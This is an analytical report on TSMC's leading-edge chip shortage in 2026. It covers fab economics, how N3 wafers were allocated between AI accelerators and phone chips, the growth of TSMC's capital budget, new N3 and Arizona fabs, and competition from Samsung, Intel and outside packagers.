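Later in January the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that TSMC was holding back AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that they could use or sell more computing capacity than they had. Thompson blamed the shortage on TSMC's decision to reduce spending in 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that TSMC's customers had lost revenue as a result, and that they would lose much more in 2028 if TSMC's investment kept growing more slowly than theirs.

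Thompson agreed that TSMC was behaving rationally, since if it built too much, it would have to pay for idle fabs and would lose its power to raise prices. But when TSMC avoids that risk, its customers bear the cost of a shortage. In his view, cloud companies couldn't solve the problem by pleading for more chips, because they would be asking TSMC to take on a risk it had already refused. He thought only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more.

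Wei had described the opposite danger on the January call, before Thompson's article appeared. The Kumamoto plan helps show how serious it is. At a reported $17 billion for 180,000 wafers a year, the fab would cost about $94,000 per wafer of annual capacity. If TSMC sold each wafer for an illustrative $20,000, it would need nearly five years of full production for revenue to match the cost of the fab, before paying for materials, electricity or staff. Subsidies would shorten that time, and fabs in Taiwan cost less.

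A simple calculation shows how TSMC and its customers can reach different conclusions about the same fab. Let $p$ be the share of the fab's capacity that TSMC expects to sell over its lifetime, $r$ the price of a wafer, $v$ the cost of making it once the fab exists, and $k$ the cost of the fab per wafer it could make. Leaving out interest and taxes, the fab pays for itself if:

$$p(r - v) > k$$

If the Kumamoto fab runs for ten years, $k$ is about $9,400. With a price of $20,000 and an assumed running cost of $5,000, TSMC needs to sell at least 63 percent of the capacity.

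AI companies have more to gain from each wafer than TSMC does. At Wei's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, each wafer used for Rubin systems goes into about $900,000 worth of data center. If chip designers and cloud companies together earned an extra profit of $60,000 per wafer, the fab would be worth building for them and TSMC as a group even if customers used only 13 percent of it. If everyone expected customers to use 40 percent, TSMC would lose money on the fab even though it would be worth building for the industry as a whole.

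The $60,000 is an assumption, but it would have to be very small to remove the difference. Thompson was therefore right that TSMC could make a sensible decision for its shareholders and still build too little for its customers. The shortage was also profitable for TSMC. Its gross margin reached 62.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because its fabs were so full. But Huang said that price increases over the previous few years had only covered inflation in the company's costs.

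Wei also had good reason to fear idle fabs. DQIndia's *TSMC's bold pivot* reports that TSMC's Japanese subsidiary lost NT$6.2 billion in the first half of 2025, when demand for car chips was weak and part of its first Kumamoto fab stood idle. It also reports that TSMC's 6-nanometer lines in Taiwan were running below 70 percent of capacity. AI companies could not simply use these lines for their latest chips. The risk is smaller for an advanced fab whose machines TSMC can reuse for a newer node, as it was doing with N5 and at Fab 15B.

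According to the analyst Baratte, TSMC tests its plans against every possible downturn because it has to invest so much for each dollar of revenue. He put the figure at 40 cents, though TSMC's accounts give about 34 cents for 2025.

Thompson's account of the past is less convincing. If TSMC had held spending at its 2022 level, it would have spent about $12 billion more. At Kumamoto's reported cost, that would have bought capacity for about 10,600 wafers a month, or 7 percent of estimated N3 capacity at the end of 2025. Even if the money had bought twice as much capacity in Taiwan, it would not have ended the shortage. TSMC would have needed to increase spending sharply in 2023, when it had unused N5 lines and its customers were cutting orders.

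TSMC said at its 2026 symposium that it would ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, Tom's Hardware reports. That is growth of about 82 percent a year. Over much of that period, packaging and memory held back AI companies more than wafers did. The cloud companies Thompson quotes were complaining about a shortage of computing capacity in general, and Google's finance chief also mentioned the pace of server deployment and data center construction. TSMC was responsible for only part of the revenue they lost.

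His comparison of spending growth is also a poor guide to 2028. Cloud companies buy buildings, power equipment and memory as well as chips, and prices for some of these were rising quickly, so TSMC could meet their demand for chips without increasing its spending at the same rate. But if, as Lu suspected, that demand grew faster than the 50-something percent a year TSMC forecast, the shortage would continue.

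The January budget is evidence against Thompson's claim that only competition could persuade TSMC to invest more. Wei raised spending after cloud companies asked him for capacity and showed him their results, although US pressure to build in Arizona may have influenced him too. Customers could also take on some of the risk. Nvidia already paid deposits and placed orders it could not cancel, and a cloud company could promise to pay for part of a new fab's capacity even if it later needed fewer chips. Such a promise would reduce the share of the fab that TSMC had to fill with uncertain orders, without the years of work needed to move a chip design to Samsung or Intel.

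## How the available wafers were divided in the first half of 2026

In the first half of 2026, nearly all of TSMC's growth came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, while revenue from smartphone chips fell. AI companies received far more wafers than a year earlier but still fewer than they wanted. Apple, TSMC's largest customer for more than a decade, could not get enough chips for the iPhone.

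| Quarter | Total revenue (US$ billion) | High-performance computing (US$ billion) | Smartphones (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 33.7 | 18.5 | 10.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 35.9 | 21.9 | 9.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 40.2 | 26.5 | 8.8 |

The amounts for 2026 are TSMC's total revenue multiplied by the percentages in its April results and its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The two category figures for 2025 are calculated backward from the following quarter's growth rates. Phone makers usually buy more chips in the second half of the year, before their autumn launches, so part of the decline is seasonal.

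### Why so many products needed N3

Most N3 wafers went into phones and PCs until 2026. The table lists the products that Chiam and colleagues found were competing for N3 capacity once AI accelerators moved to the node.

| Company | Products that use N3 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs, NVLink 6 switches | Starting to replace Blackwell, an N5-family product |
| Google, through Broadcom | TPU v7 and v8 | v7 in production since 2025, v8 starting |
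| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers early in the year, most output in the second half |
| AMD | MI350X and some supporting dies of the MI400 | Compute dies of the MI400 use N2 |
| Meta | MTIA accelerators | Much smaller volumes |
| Apple | A17 to A19 phone chips, M3 to M5 Mac chips | In production |
| Qualcomm and MediaTek | Snapdragon 8 Elite and Dimensity phone chips | In production |
| Intel | Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors | In production |

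Defects affect large dies most, which gives accelerator designers a reason to wait until a node has matured. By 2026 N3 had been in production for more than three years, while N2 had only just reached volume production. The accelerators also needed supporting chips, including CPUs and some of the signal processors in the optical network connections of Rubin systems.

Demand for CPUs was also rising because AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, need more CPU processing than chatbots do. In July C.C. Wei told analysts that nearly all the companies designing CPUs for this work were TSMC customers.

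### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the split

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They counted CPUs and network chips for AI systems as well as accelerators. The percentages come from a model based on forecasts for each product. TSMC does not publish customers' shares, so nobody outside the company can check the split directly.

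AI companies will get about 650,000 N3 wafers in 2026 if TSMC makes 1.1 million in total, the minimum that the model implies. They will get nearly 1.1 million if TSMC makes 1.8 million, as Global Semi Research's capacity estimate suggests.

TSMC's revenue fits the higher total better. N3 accounted for 25 percent of wafer revenue in the first quarter and 30 percent in the second, or about $18.5 billion over the six months if wafers make up 88 percent of total revenue. At an illustrative price of $20,000 each, that is 925,000 wafers, close to the 900,000 that a capacity of 150,000 a month would provide. If TSMC had sold only 550,000 wafers, half of 1.1 million, the average price would have to be about $34,000 to produce the same revenue.

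Under the 2027 forecast, if TSMC increases N3 output by a quarter, AI companies would receive about 80 percent more N3 wafers than in 2026, while all other customers together would receive less than half their 2026 total. Phone makers had already planned to move many of their chips to N2, but Chiam and colleagues think the shortage made them move sooner.

In *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, the technology analyst Bajarin (2026) estimated that Apple alone would take 37 percent of N3 in 2026. If AI also took nearly 60 percent, only 3 or 4 percent would remain for Qualcomm, MediaTek, Intel and everyone else. That is implausibly little, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Bajarin published his in January, two months before Chiam and colleagues published theirs, and forecasts for phone sales were falling in between.

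Bajarin also forecast what TSMC's largest customers would pay it across all nodes. He expected Nvidia to overtake Apple, paying about $33 billion to Apple's $27 billion. Broadcom would rise from seventh place to fourth, with spending up 132 percent to about $12 billion. He expected Nvidia and Broadcom, which TSMC had turned down in January, to gain the most. On these figures, the two would together account for more than 60 percent of TSMC's growth in 2026.

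### Trading phone chips for accelerators

Chiam and colleagues thought phone makers were the most likely source of extra N3 wafers, because rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, which might reduce sales. They calculated how many accelerators TSMC could make if phone makers gave up part of their 437,000 wafers.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubin GPUs per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPU v7s per wafer |
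|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | 4.6 | about 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | 6.4 | about 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two results for Rubin differ only because of rounding. A fifth of 0.7 million is 0.14 million, which rounds to 0.1 million, so 6.4 GPUs per wafer is the better figure.

Chiam and colleagues' figure is still very low. By a simple geometric count, a wafer holds enough 800-square-millimeter dies for 32 two-die accelerators if every die works, or 21 at a yield of 67 percent. The public part of their study does not explain why their figure is lower.

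Other chips in Rubin systems probably account for some of the difference but not all. At a yield of 67 percent, a wafer supplies 43 good large dies. If that were enough for only 6.4 GPUs, each GPU would need nearly seven dies, two in its own package and almost five elsewhere in the system. Nvidia's current systems have one CPU for every two GPUs, so CPUs would account for only a small part of those five unless each contained several large dies. Poor yield alone would explain the difference only if about 20 percent of the GPU dies worked. That would be surprising on a mature node, especially since Nvidia can sell dies with some damaged units.

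ASML, which makes lithography machines, gave a much lower estimate. It put a Blackwell system with 72 GPUs at 2.5 wafers, including memory and storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple concedes it is constrained by TSMC's supply of advanced chips*. But the system's 144 GPU dies, at 800 square millimeters each, would take 2.2 wafers even if every one worked, which leaves only 0.3 wafers for everything else, including the memory. ASML's figure is therefore too low to cover all the silicon in the system.

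The extra accelerators would also need more HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 percent fall in phone and PC shipments would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so memory makers that converted the freed capacity could meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand. With a 10 percent fall, the lower end of the researchers' main forecast, they could meet about 8 to 11 percent.

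Memory makers also had little reason to convert ordinary memory production to HBM, because ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so. Chiam and colleagues expected that accelerator companies would have to pay more in the next round of price negotiations.

Packaging is harder to judge. In January, Bajarin wrote that CoWoS was still the main limit, with demand 15 to 20 percent above supply even though capacity was growing by about 70 percent a year. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming easier to get. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed competitors' packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His comments support Bajarin's view and suggest that at least some customers could have used more wafers if they had been able to package them.

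### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

TechSpot, citing DIGITIMES, reported that TSMC was giving priority to a small group of "loyal" customers. Much of the N3 capacity was going to Apple and Nvidia, with smaller amounts for AMD and Intel. Broadcom and other designers of custom chips were having trouble increasing production, and many companies could get no capacity. Chiam and colleagues also wrote that TSMC was favoring some customers, but they thought it was prioritizing AI companies over consumer electronics companies, which would put Apple at a disadvantage.

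In April, Wei said that although capacity was tight, TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". He had good reason to say so, since many of TSMC's customers compete with each other and must trust it with unreleased designs. But the reports of favoritism don't describe any case in which TSMC took wafers promised to one customer and gave them to another.

Large customers can end up with most of the wafers even if TSMC treats everyone alike, because it promises capacity well in advance. Tom's Hardware explains that a customer that has booked capacity can usually keep it through several products. A company that has bought in large volumes for years therefore starts with a large allocation, while a newcomer has to wait for TSMC to add capacity or for another customer to give some up. In March a Broadcom manager told Lee that many customers were signing supply agreements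 for three or four years, which would leave even less for newcomers.

TSMC still has to decide who gets the capacity it adds. Wei said in July that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because it is a chief executive's job to be aggressive. TSMC also checks whether the data centers are being built and will have racks ready, so that its chips do not end up in storage. This favors customers with a finished building and a power supply over those with only a plan.

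TSMC also considers which products its wafers will be used for, though it does not favor companies out of loyalty. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (custom accelerators such as TPUs). If all the new wafers went to GPUs, some of those GPUs would have no CPUs to work with.

TSMC does not sell wafers to the highest bidder, though money helps. Wei said he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. He wanted TSMC to earn enough to keep expanding and its customers to succeed. TSMC's gross margin still rose from 62.3 percent at the end of 2025 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because its costs fell and its fabs were fuller.

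An auction might not have strongly favored AI chips over chips for expensive phones. A wafer yields about 580 phone chips, enough for $580,000 worth of phones at an assumed $1,000 each. The same wafer would supply 6.4 Rubin GPUs, which would bring in about $630,000 to $850,000 at the revenue per GPU that Nvidia expects from its Ohio project. Apple could therefore have afforded to bid for wafers, but a company selling $300 phones could not.

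TSMC had other reasons to favor AI chips. Their larger dies and more complicated packaging, which TSMC can also sell, raise the price of each chip, according to Chiam and colleagues. AI was also TSMC's main source of growth, and AI developers had made commitments for several years ahead, while the phone market was hardly growing.

Paying in advance can also help customers get wafers. On Broadcom's earnings call in June, Timothy Arcuri of UBS said that some of its competitors seemed able to find $20 billion and get more wafers. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, answered that getting supply was "not just about dropping money", but added that dropping money did work, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

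### Broadcom's supply

Broadcom seemed to contradict itself in March. On 4 March, Tan told investors that the company had secured leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates for 2026 through 2028, TrendForce reported. On 24 March, Broadcom's Natarajan Ramachandran told reporters that he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite" a few years earlier, but that it had now "choked the supply chain in 2026".

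Ramachandran and Tan were probably talking about different things. Tan was talking about Broadcom's own contracts, while Ramachandran, who works in the division that makes chips for sending data through cables and optical fibers, was describing the whole supply chain. Ramachandran also complained of shortages of lasers and circuit boards. The wait for boards used in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, had grown from about six weeks to six months, according to BTW Media.

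Tan's statement is also compatible with The Information's January report. "Secured" means that Broadcom had enough for its plans. TSMC may have offered more wafers by March, or Broadcom may have planned around what it could get. Broadcom buys nearly all its wafers from TSMC, so its plans could not have gone far beyond what TSMC offered.

By June, Tan was promising slightly less, saying that Broadcom had enough supply for 2026 and 2027 but was still working on 2028 and 2029. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted far more computing capacity than Broadcom had expected six months before, so demand had probably outgrown the earlier arrangements for 2028. When Arcuri asked whether Broadcom could get more wafers and memory if a customer suddenly needed them, Tan answered, "By and large, yes."

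Broadcom's sales suggest that it got a large increase in wafers. Its revenue from AI chips was $8.4 billion in the quarter to 1 February, 106 percent more than a year earlier. Broadcom (2026) reported $10.8 billion for the quarter to 3 May, up 143 percent, and expected $16 billion in the next quarter. Because making and packaging an N3 chip takes more than four months, many of the wafers for that $16 billion must have entered production around the turn of the year, when TSMC was telling Broadcom it could not have all it wanted.

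These figures are only a rough guide to TPU production. Network chips made up almost 40 percent of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to May, and many buyers used them with other companies' accelerators.

### Nvidia's supply

NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to 26 April, up 85 percent from a year earlier. Data center revenue grew 92 percent to $75.2 billion.

Nearly all of this growth came before Rubin. According to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, Rubin systems had their first quarter of production shipments between August and October 2026 and brought in nearly $20 billion. In the first half of the year Nvidia was still selling mainly Blackwell, which TSMC makes on N5 lines, so its results for that period are of little use for estimating how many N3 wafers it received.

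The later Rubin sales give a better estimate of Nvidia's wafer use. At the revenue per GPU that Nvidia expects in Ohio, $20 billion in sales would represent about 150,000 to 200,000 GPUs. At the rate implied by Chiam and colleagues, those GPUs would need 24,000 to 32,000 wafers, or roughly a tenth of a quarter's N3 output on the lower estimate of the total. Nvidia must have received more than that, since it was also preparing for larger shipments later. Even so, TPUs and phone chips probably used more N3 wafers than Rubin did for much of the first half.

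Nvidia was also committing to purchases much further ahead. In May its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put its total supply at $145 billion, including stock on hand, promised purchases and advance payments to suppliers (MarketBeat, 2026). With a gross margin of about 75 percent, a quarter's sales of $81.6 billion would cost Nvidia about $20 billion to produce. The supply would last seven quarters at that rate, but less if sales kept growing quickly. The $145 billion also covers memory and other parts, and Nvidia did not say how much of it was for TSMC.

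### Could the companies grow this fast during a shortage?

Both companies' results are consistent with the shortage, because sales can grow from the previous year while supply still falls short of what customers want now. In Bajarin's model, Broadcom's spending at TSMC more than doubles, but TSMC still makes 20 to 25 percent fewer wafers than customers would buy if there were no limit. Demand would then be 25 to 33 percent above supply, much less than the factor of three that Wei reportedly mentioned in November.

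In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested to Wei that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50 percent above supply, and asked whether the gap was in fact much larger. Wei declined to give a number but said the gap was "very big".

Idle lines at TSMC or unsold chips at its customers would be better evidence against a shortage. TSMC's fabs were getting fuller. Broadcom's inventory nearly doubled in six months to $4.3 billion, but it was still too small to suggest hoarding. Its forecast for the next quarter implied costs of about $7.6 billion, so the inventory would last only about 52 days. Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's chief financial officer, said the company was preparing for faster sales in the second half of the year.

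Broadcom's order book is less useful as evidence. The company took more than $30 billion of orders for AI chips in the quarter to May, almost three times what it shipped. Tan said many of these orders were for later delivery, and that customers were ordering early because they also had to arrange power and data center space. He denied that a shortage of Broadcom's components was the reason.

### Apple and the smaller customers

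On 29 January, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that the company could not get enough 3-nanometer chips for its phones, Fortune (2026) reported. iPhone sales had risen 23 percent in the previous quarter, and Cook said that Apple had less flexibility than usual to increase supply. After allowing for the shortage, Apple expected total revenue to grow by 13 to 16 percent in the quarter to March.

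Revenue was $111.2 billion, slightly above that range. According to MacRumors, Cook said it would have been higher with enough supply, and that the availability of advanced nodes was the main limit on iPhone sales.

On Apple's call of 30 July, Cook said he expected supply constraints to have a significantly larger effect in the quarter to September (MacRumors, *Apple Warns of Growing Supply Constraints for iPhone, iPad, and Mac*, 2026). *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the constraints as severe. Memory was a separate problem, because Apple could still buy it but had to pay more each quarter.

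Cook said that suppliers were not at fault and that the iPhone and Mac had sold much better than Apple expected. If that is right, Apple probably received the wafers it had booked but could not get more when its forecast proved too low. In an ordinary year TSMC might have had spare N3 capacity and could have delivered more chips within several months, but AI companies had taken that capacity. Cook also had a reason to be polite about a supplier that Apple could not replace, so TSMC may still have given Apple less than it asked for.

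Apple's trouble is also a reason to doubt that phone makers would release many N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected phone shipments to fall by a little over 10 percent, although phone companies had ordered enough chips for slight growth. But Wei said in April that higher memory prices were hurting mainly cheap phones and PCs, while expensive phones were doing better. N3 chips go mostly into expensive phones. Overall phone sales could therefore fall substantially without freeing nearly as large a share of N3 wafers, and any that Qualcomm or MediaTek gave up might go to Apple instead of Nvidia.

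Smaller companies could not offer TSMC orders on Apple's scale or pay billions of dollars in advance. Chiam and colleagues expected customers without enough N3 wafers to keep selling older products for longer or to move straight to N2. Moving to N2 requires a new design, and N2 was also scarce. It accounted for only 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the large phone makers and AMD were already waiting for it.

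## New capacity, other suppliers and the state of supply in December 2026

At the end of 2026 TSMC still could not make as many advanced chips as its customers wanted, and it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. During the year it changed its policy on N3, raised its budget and promised more fabs in Arizona. The first of the new N3 buildings would start production in 2027.

### The change of policy on N3

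In October 2025 TSMC was still reserving its new buildings for N2. On 16 April 2026 it announced that it would build more N3 capacity because of AI demand.

Wei explained the old policy by saying that TSMC keeps its land in Taiwan for the newest node because production at that node has to work closely with research and development. An extra N3 fab takes up a site that a newer node could use. It is also a financial risk if customers leave N3 soon after the fab opens.

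That risk looked smaller in April, when Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average in the second half of 2026. He said margins on earlier nodes had generally become very high once TSMC had fully depreciated the machines. TSMC has to pay for new machines in a new fab, but it can convert most of them to a neighboring node if N3 orders fall.

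Only one of the three N3 fabs that Wei described as new, the one in Tainan, was an addition to TSMC's plans. TSMC had already planned N3 production at its second Arizona fab and had chosen N3 for Kumamoto in February. It added another Tainan fab in October, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese article with a transcript of that month's earnings call.

| N3 site | Start of volume production, as of April 2026 | As of October 2026 |
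|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first added fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second added fab | Not planned | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

The first Tainan fab will probably not reach full output until 2028 or 2029, allowing for the usual ramp-up. Global Semi Research expected a new Tainan phase to make 25,000 wafers a month. If the first fab can do that, it will supply 300,000 wafers a year, enough for about 5.5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems.

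TSMC was expanding N2 faster. At its 2026 symposium, it showed N2 capacity growing by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July whether these rates still held, Wei said the plans were now bigger. In October, he expected annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

TSMC also identified the old fabs it would close as Fab 2, which uses 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5, which uses 8-inch wafers. It would use their space to support leading-edge production.

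### How much N3 output grew in 2026

TSMC's revenue shows that N3 customers received many more wafers as the year went on. The table applies TSMC's percentage for each node to wafer revenue, which is assumed to be 88 percent of total revenue.

| Node | First quarter (US$ billion) | Second quarter (US$ billion) | Third quarter (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Not reported | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| N3 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
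| N5 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| N7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

N3 revenue rose 72 percent in two quarters. Outside estimates put N3 capacity at 150,000 wafers a month early in the year and about 180,000 by the fourth quarter, an increase of only 20 percent. Prices would have had to rise 43 percent to explain the difference. That is unlikely, because Wei told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). TSMC probably either shipped fewer than 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first quarter or produced more wafers on its lines than the estimates assumed.

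Revenue from N5 hardly changed. This is consistent with TSMC converting some N5 machines to N3 while the remaining N5 lines stayed full.

### The 2026 budget and the plan for Arizona

| Announced | 2026 capital budget (US$ billion) | Expected revenue growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 52–56 | Close to 30% |
| April | Near the top of 52–56 | Above 30% |
| July | 60–64 | Slightly above 40% |
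| October | 60–64 | About 44% |

In April Wei said TSMC was trying to get equipment delivered earlier. In July he attributed the larger spending increase to customers pressing TSMC for capacity and to higher machine prices, but did not say how much each contributed. Some of the added money therefore covered higher prices for machines that TSMC already meant to buy.

In October TSMC raised its sales forecast but left its capital spending budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. TSMC would have had difficulty spending a larger budget. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it needed to spend another $19.4 billion to $23.4 billion in the last quarter to reach the existing range of $60 billion to $64 billion. The most it had spent in any previous quarter was $15.7 billion.

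Growth of 44 percent implies revenue of about $176 billion, $17 billion more than TSMC had forecast in January. Spending would be 34 to 36 percent of revenue, about the same share as in 2025. TSMC was investing much more, but only in proportion to its sales. That supports Ben Thompson's description of TSMC as cautious, though a steady share of fast-growing sales still pays for many fabs.

Analysts expected TSMC's spending to rise again in 2027. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey cited by 张 was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. If TSMC spent $75 billion in 2027, it would need to spend about $63 billion in 2028 to reach the three-year total of $200 billion that Bruce Lu had asked about in January.

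The Arizona plan covers a longer period. On 16 July TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already promised to invest there. Wei said the money would probably pay for at least four more fabs, counting packaging plants. Fortune (2026) reported that TSMC had previously planned six. The new wafer fabs are for N2 and later nodes, so they will not add N3 capacity.

Analysts asked twice for a schedule. Wei said TSMC had a plan, but that the dates would depend on the market and customers' demand. TSMC therefore intends to invest the $100 billion but can slow its spending if orders weaken. In October, Wei said TSMC was also evaluating sites in Texas and had sent a team there.

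张's summary of the October call gives nearly 25 TSMC projects under construction worldwide, but the transcript in the same article gives nearly 20 fabs. The lower figure matches Wei's breakdown of 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

### No date for supply to catch up

During 2026, TSMC became less definite about when the shortage would end. In January, Wei hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. In April, he expected supply to stay very tight, and in June he told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand.

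In July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether TSMC would still be short of capacity at the end of 2027. Wei did not answer directly, but said demand would be very strong until probably 2029 or 2030, although he was not sure whether it would dip in between.

On the October call, TSMC gave a firmer forecast for 2027, when it expected supply to be tighter than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, for the South Korean news site iNews24. It gave no forecast for later years. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was adding capacity.

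Those requests may be inflated, but TSMC said that its own estimate of demand was also above what it could supply.

### Why changing foundries takes years

On TSMC's January call, Wei estimated that it takes three to five years to go from the start of design to volume production. By that estimate, a company that began moving a chip in January 2026 would reach volume production between early 2029 and early 2031.

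Engineers spend most of the first stage rebuilding the chip. Each foundry has its own rules for how narrow and how close together the wires and transistors can be. It also has its own library of small standard circuits, and engineers have to reassemble the chip from that library. An accelerator also needs larger ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that exchange data with HBM. Another company often designs these blocks and has to produce a version for the new process.

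A circuit moved from TSMC to Samsung or Intel will run at a different speed and draw a different amount of power, even if it performs the same calculation. TSMC's N3 uses fin-shaped transistors. Samsung's 3-nanometer process and Intel's 18A surround the transistor's channel with the gate that controls it, and 18A also delivers power from the back of the wafer. Engineers therefore have to recheck the timing, power supply and heat of the whole chip.

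They then make test chips, which take months to fabricate. A serious error requires new masks (the plates that carry the patterns lithography machines project onto the wafer) and another wait. Once the design works, the foundry still has to raise its yield and install enough capacity. If the foundry has to build a fab first, the customer can work on its design during construction.

Wei said in July that the whole process takes about five years. He quoted a customer as saying that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk at 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can go to the next store. Wei has an obvious interest in making TSMC's rivals look hard to use, but switching does require technical work. The decision is also difficult because a design that a customer moves now may not be ready until TSMC's own new fabs are running.

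A company can avoid some of this by designing a new product for another foundry from the start. It can also have less demanding chips made elsewhere and keep its TSMC allocation for the main accelerator.

### Samsung, Intel and outside packagers

The table separates orders from talks, as TSMC's executives and the analysts on its calls described them between April and October 2026.

| Supplier | Work | Customer or product | Status |
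|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Wafers | Nvidia's LPU, an AI chip | Samsung makes the current version |
| Samsung | Wafers | Tesla | Signed deals |
| Samsung and Intel | Wafers | Several unnamed US companies | Reported talks |
| Intel | Packaging | Unnamed AI chip customers | Customers considering it |
| ASE, Amkor and similar firms | Packaging | TSMC's customers | TSMC working with outside firms to add capacity |
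| Terafab | Wafers | Tesla and SpaceX | Planned, in talks with TSMC |

The evidence of AI wafer orders was strongest for Samsung, but its production of Nvidia's LPU does not show that Nvidia moved a chip away from TSMC. Charles Shi of Needham said in April that the LPU came from a business Nvidia had acquired and was made at Samsung for historical reasons. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next version, so Samsung could lose the product.

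Tesla is a better example of a customer choosing a second foundry. Hariharan suggested that TSMC was losing such customers mainly because its capacity was tight. Wei did not confirm this, and said only that Tesla was still a customer and that new fabs take time.

The evidence of wafer orders for Intel was weaker. In July Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said that several US companies were apparently in contact with TSMC's competitors, but he didn't name any company, product or quantity. Wei called Intel a "formidable" competitor. Nobody on the April or July calls mentioned a signed order for Intel to make wafers for an AI accelerator.

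Intel could help sooner with packaging. Its method, EMIB, joins neighboring dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, so the package does not need a large interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. TSMC would still make the accelerator dies and Intel would package them, so the customer would not have to redesign the chip for another wafer process. The customer would still have to design the package for EMIB, and the dies' connections would have to suit it.

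Wei welcomed this competition because it would help TSMC sell wafers, which is also why TSMC works with outside packaging firms. He pointed out that ASE's packaging business had not made ASE a rival in wafers. None of these packagers can help a customer that is short of N3 wafers.

EMIB was also unproven at very large sizes. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages of about 4,300 square millimeters, five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he thought no other company could do so. TSMC was developing versions nine and 14 times the exposure area. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would take over the work if a competitor failed to deliver, Wei did not answer directly, but said that TSMC's first priority was getting customers' products to market.

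Terafab was the most ambitious alternative and the furthest from producing chips. In April, soon after Elon Musk announced the project, Wei responded to questions about it by saying there are "no shortcuts" in building fabs. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity itself, which would turn a possible competitor into another TSMC production site. Wei said several arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the fab. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who saw the October call as TSMC showing its bargaining power more openly.

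Competition seemed to matter more to Wei as the year went on. In April he said TSMC based its capacity plans on customers' demand, not on competitors. In July he said TSMC always considered the competition, and in October he said it had no intention of leaving business to others. These statements give some support to Thompson's argument that rivals would make TSMC invest more. But the main changes in 2026 also followed higher sales and repeated requests from customers, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributed.

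Rival foundries also need years to expand. Chan noted that ASML planned to increase its capacity for 2028 to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel will compete for these machines.

### Nvidia's sales and Broadcom's supply

On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's data center business brought in $108 billion, which was about 93 percent of total revenue and 43 percent more than it had brought in two quarters before.

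TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing grew at nearly the same rate, from $21.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $31.8 billion in the third. This suggests that Nvidia's growth came partly from more chips, not only from higher prices for its systems. The category includes many other customers, so these figures don't show Nvidia's share.

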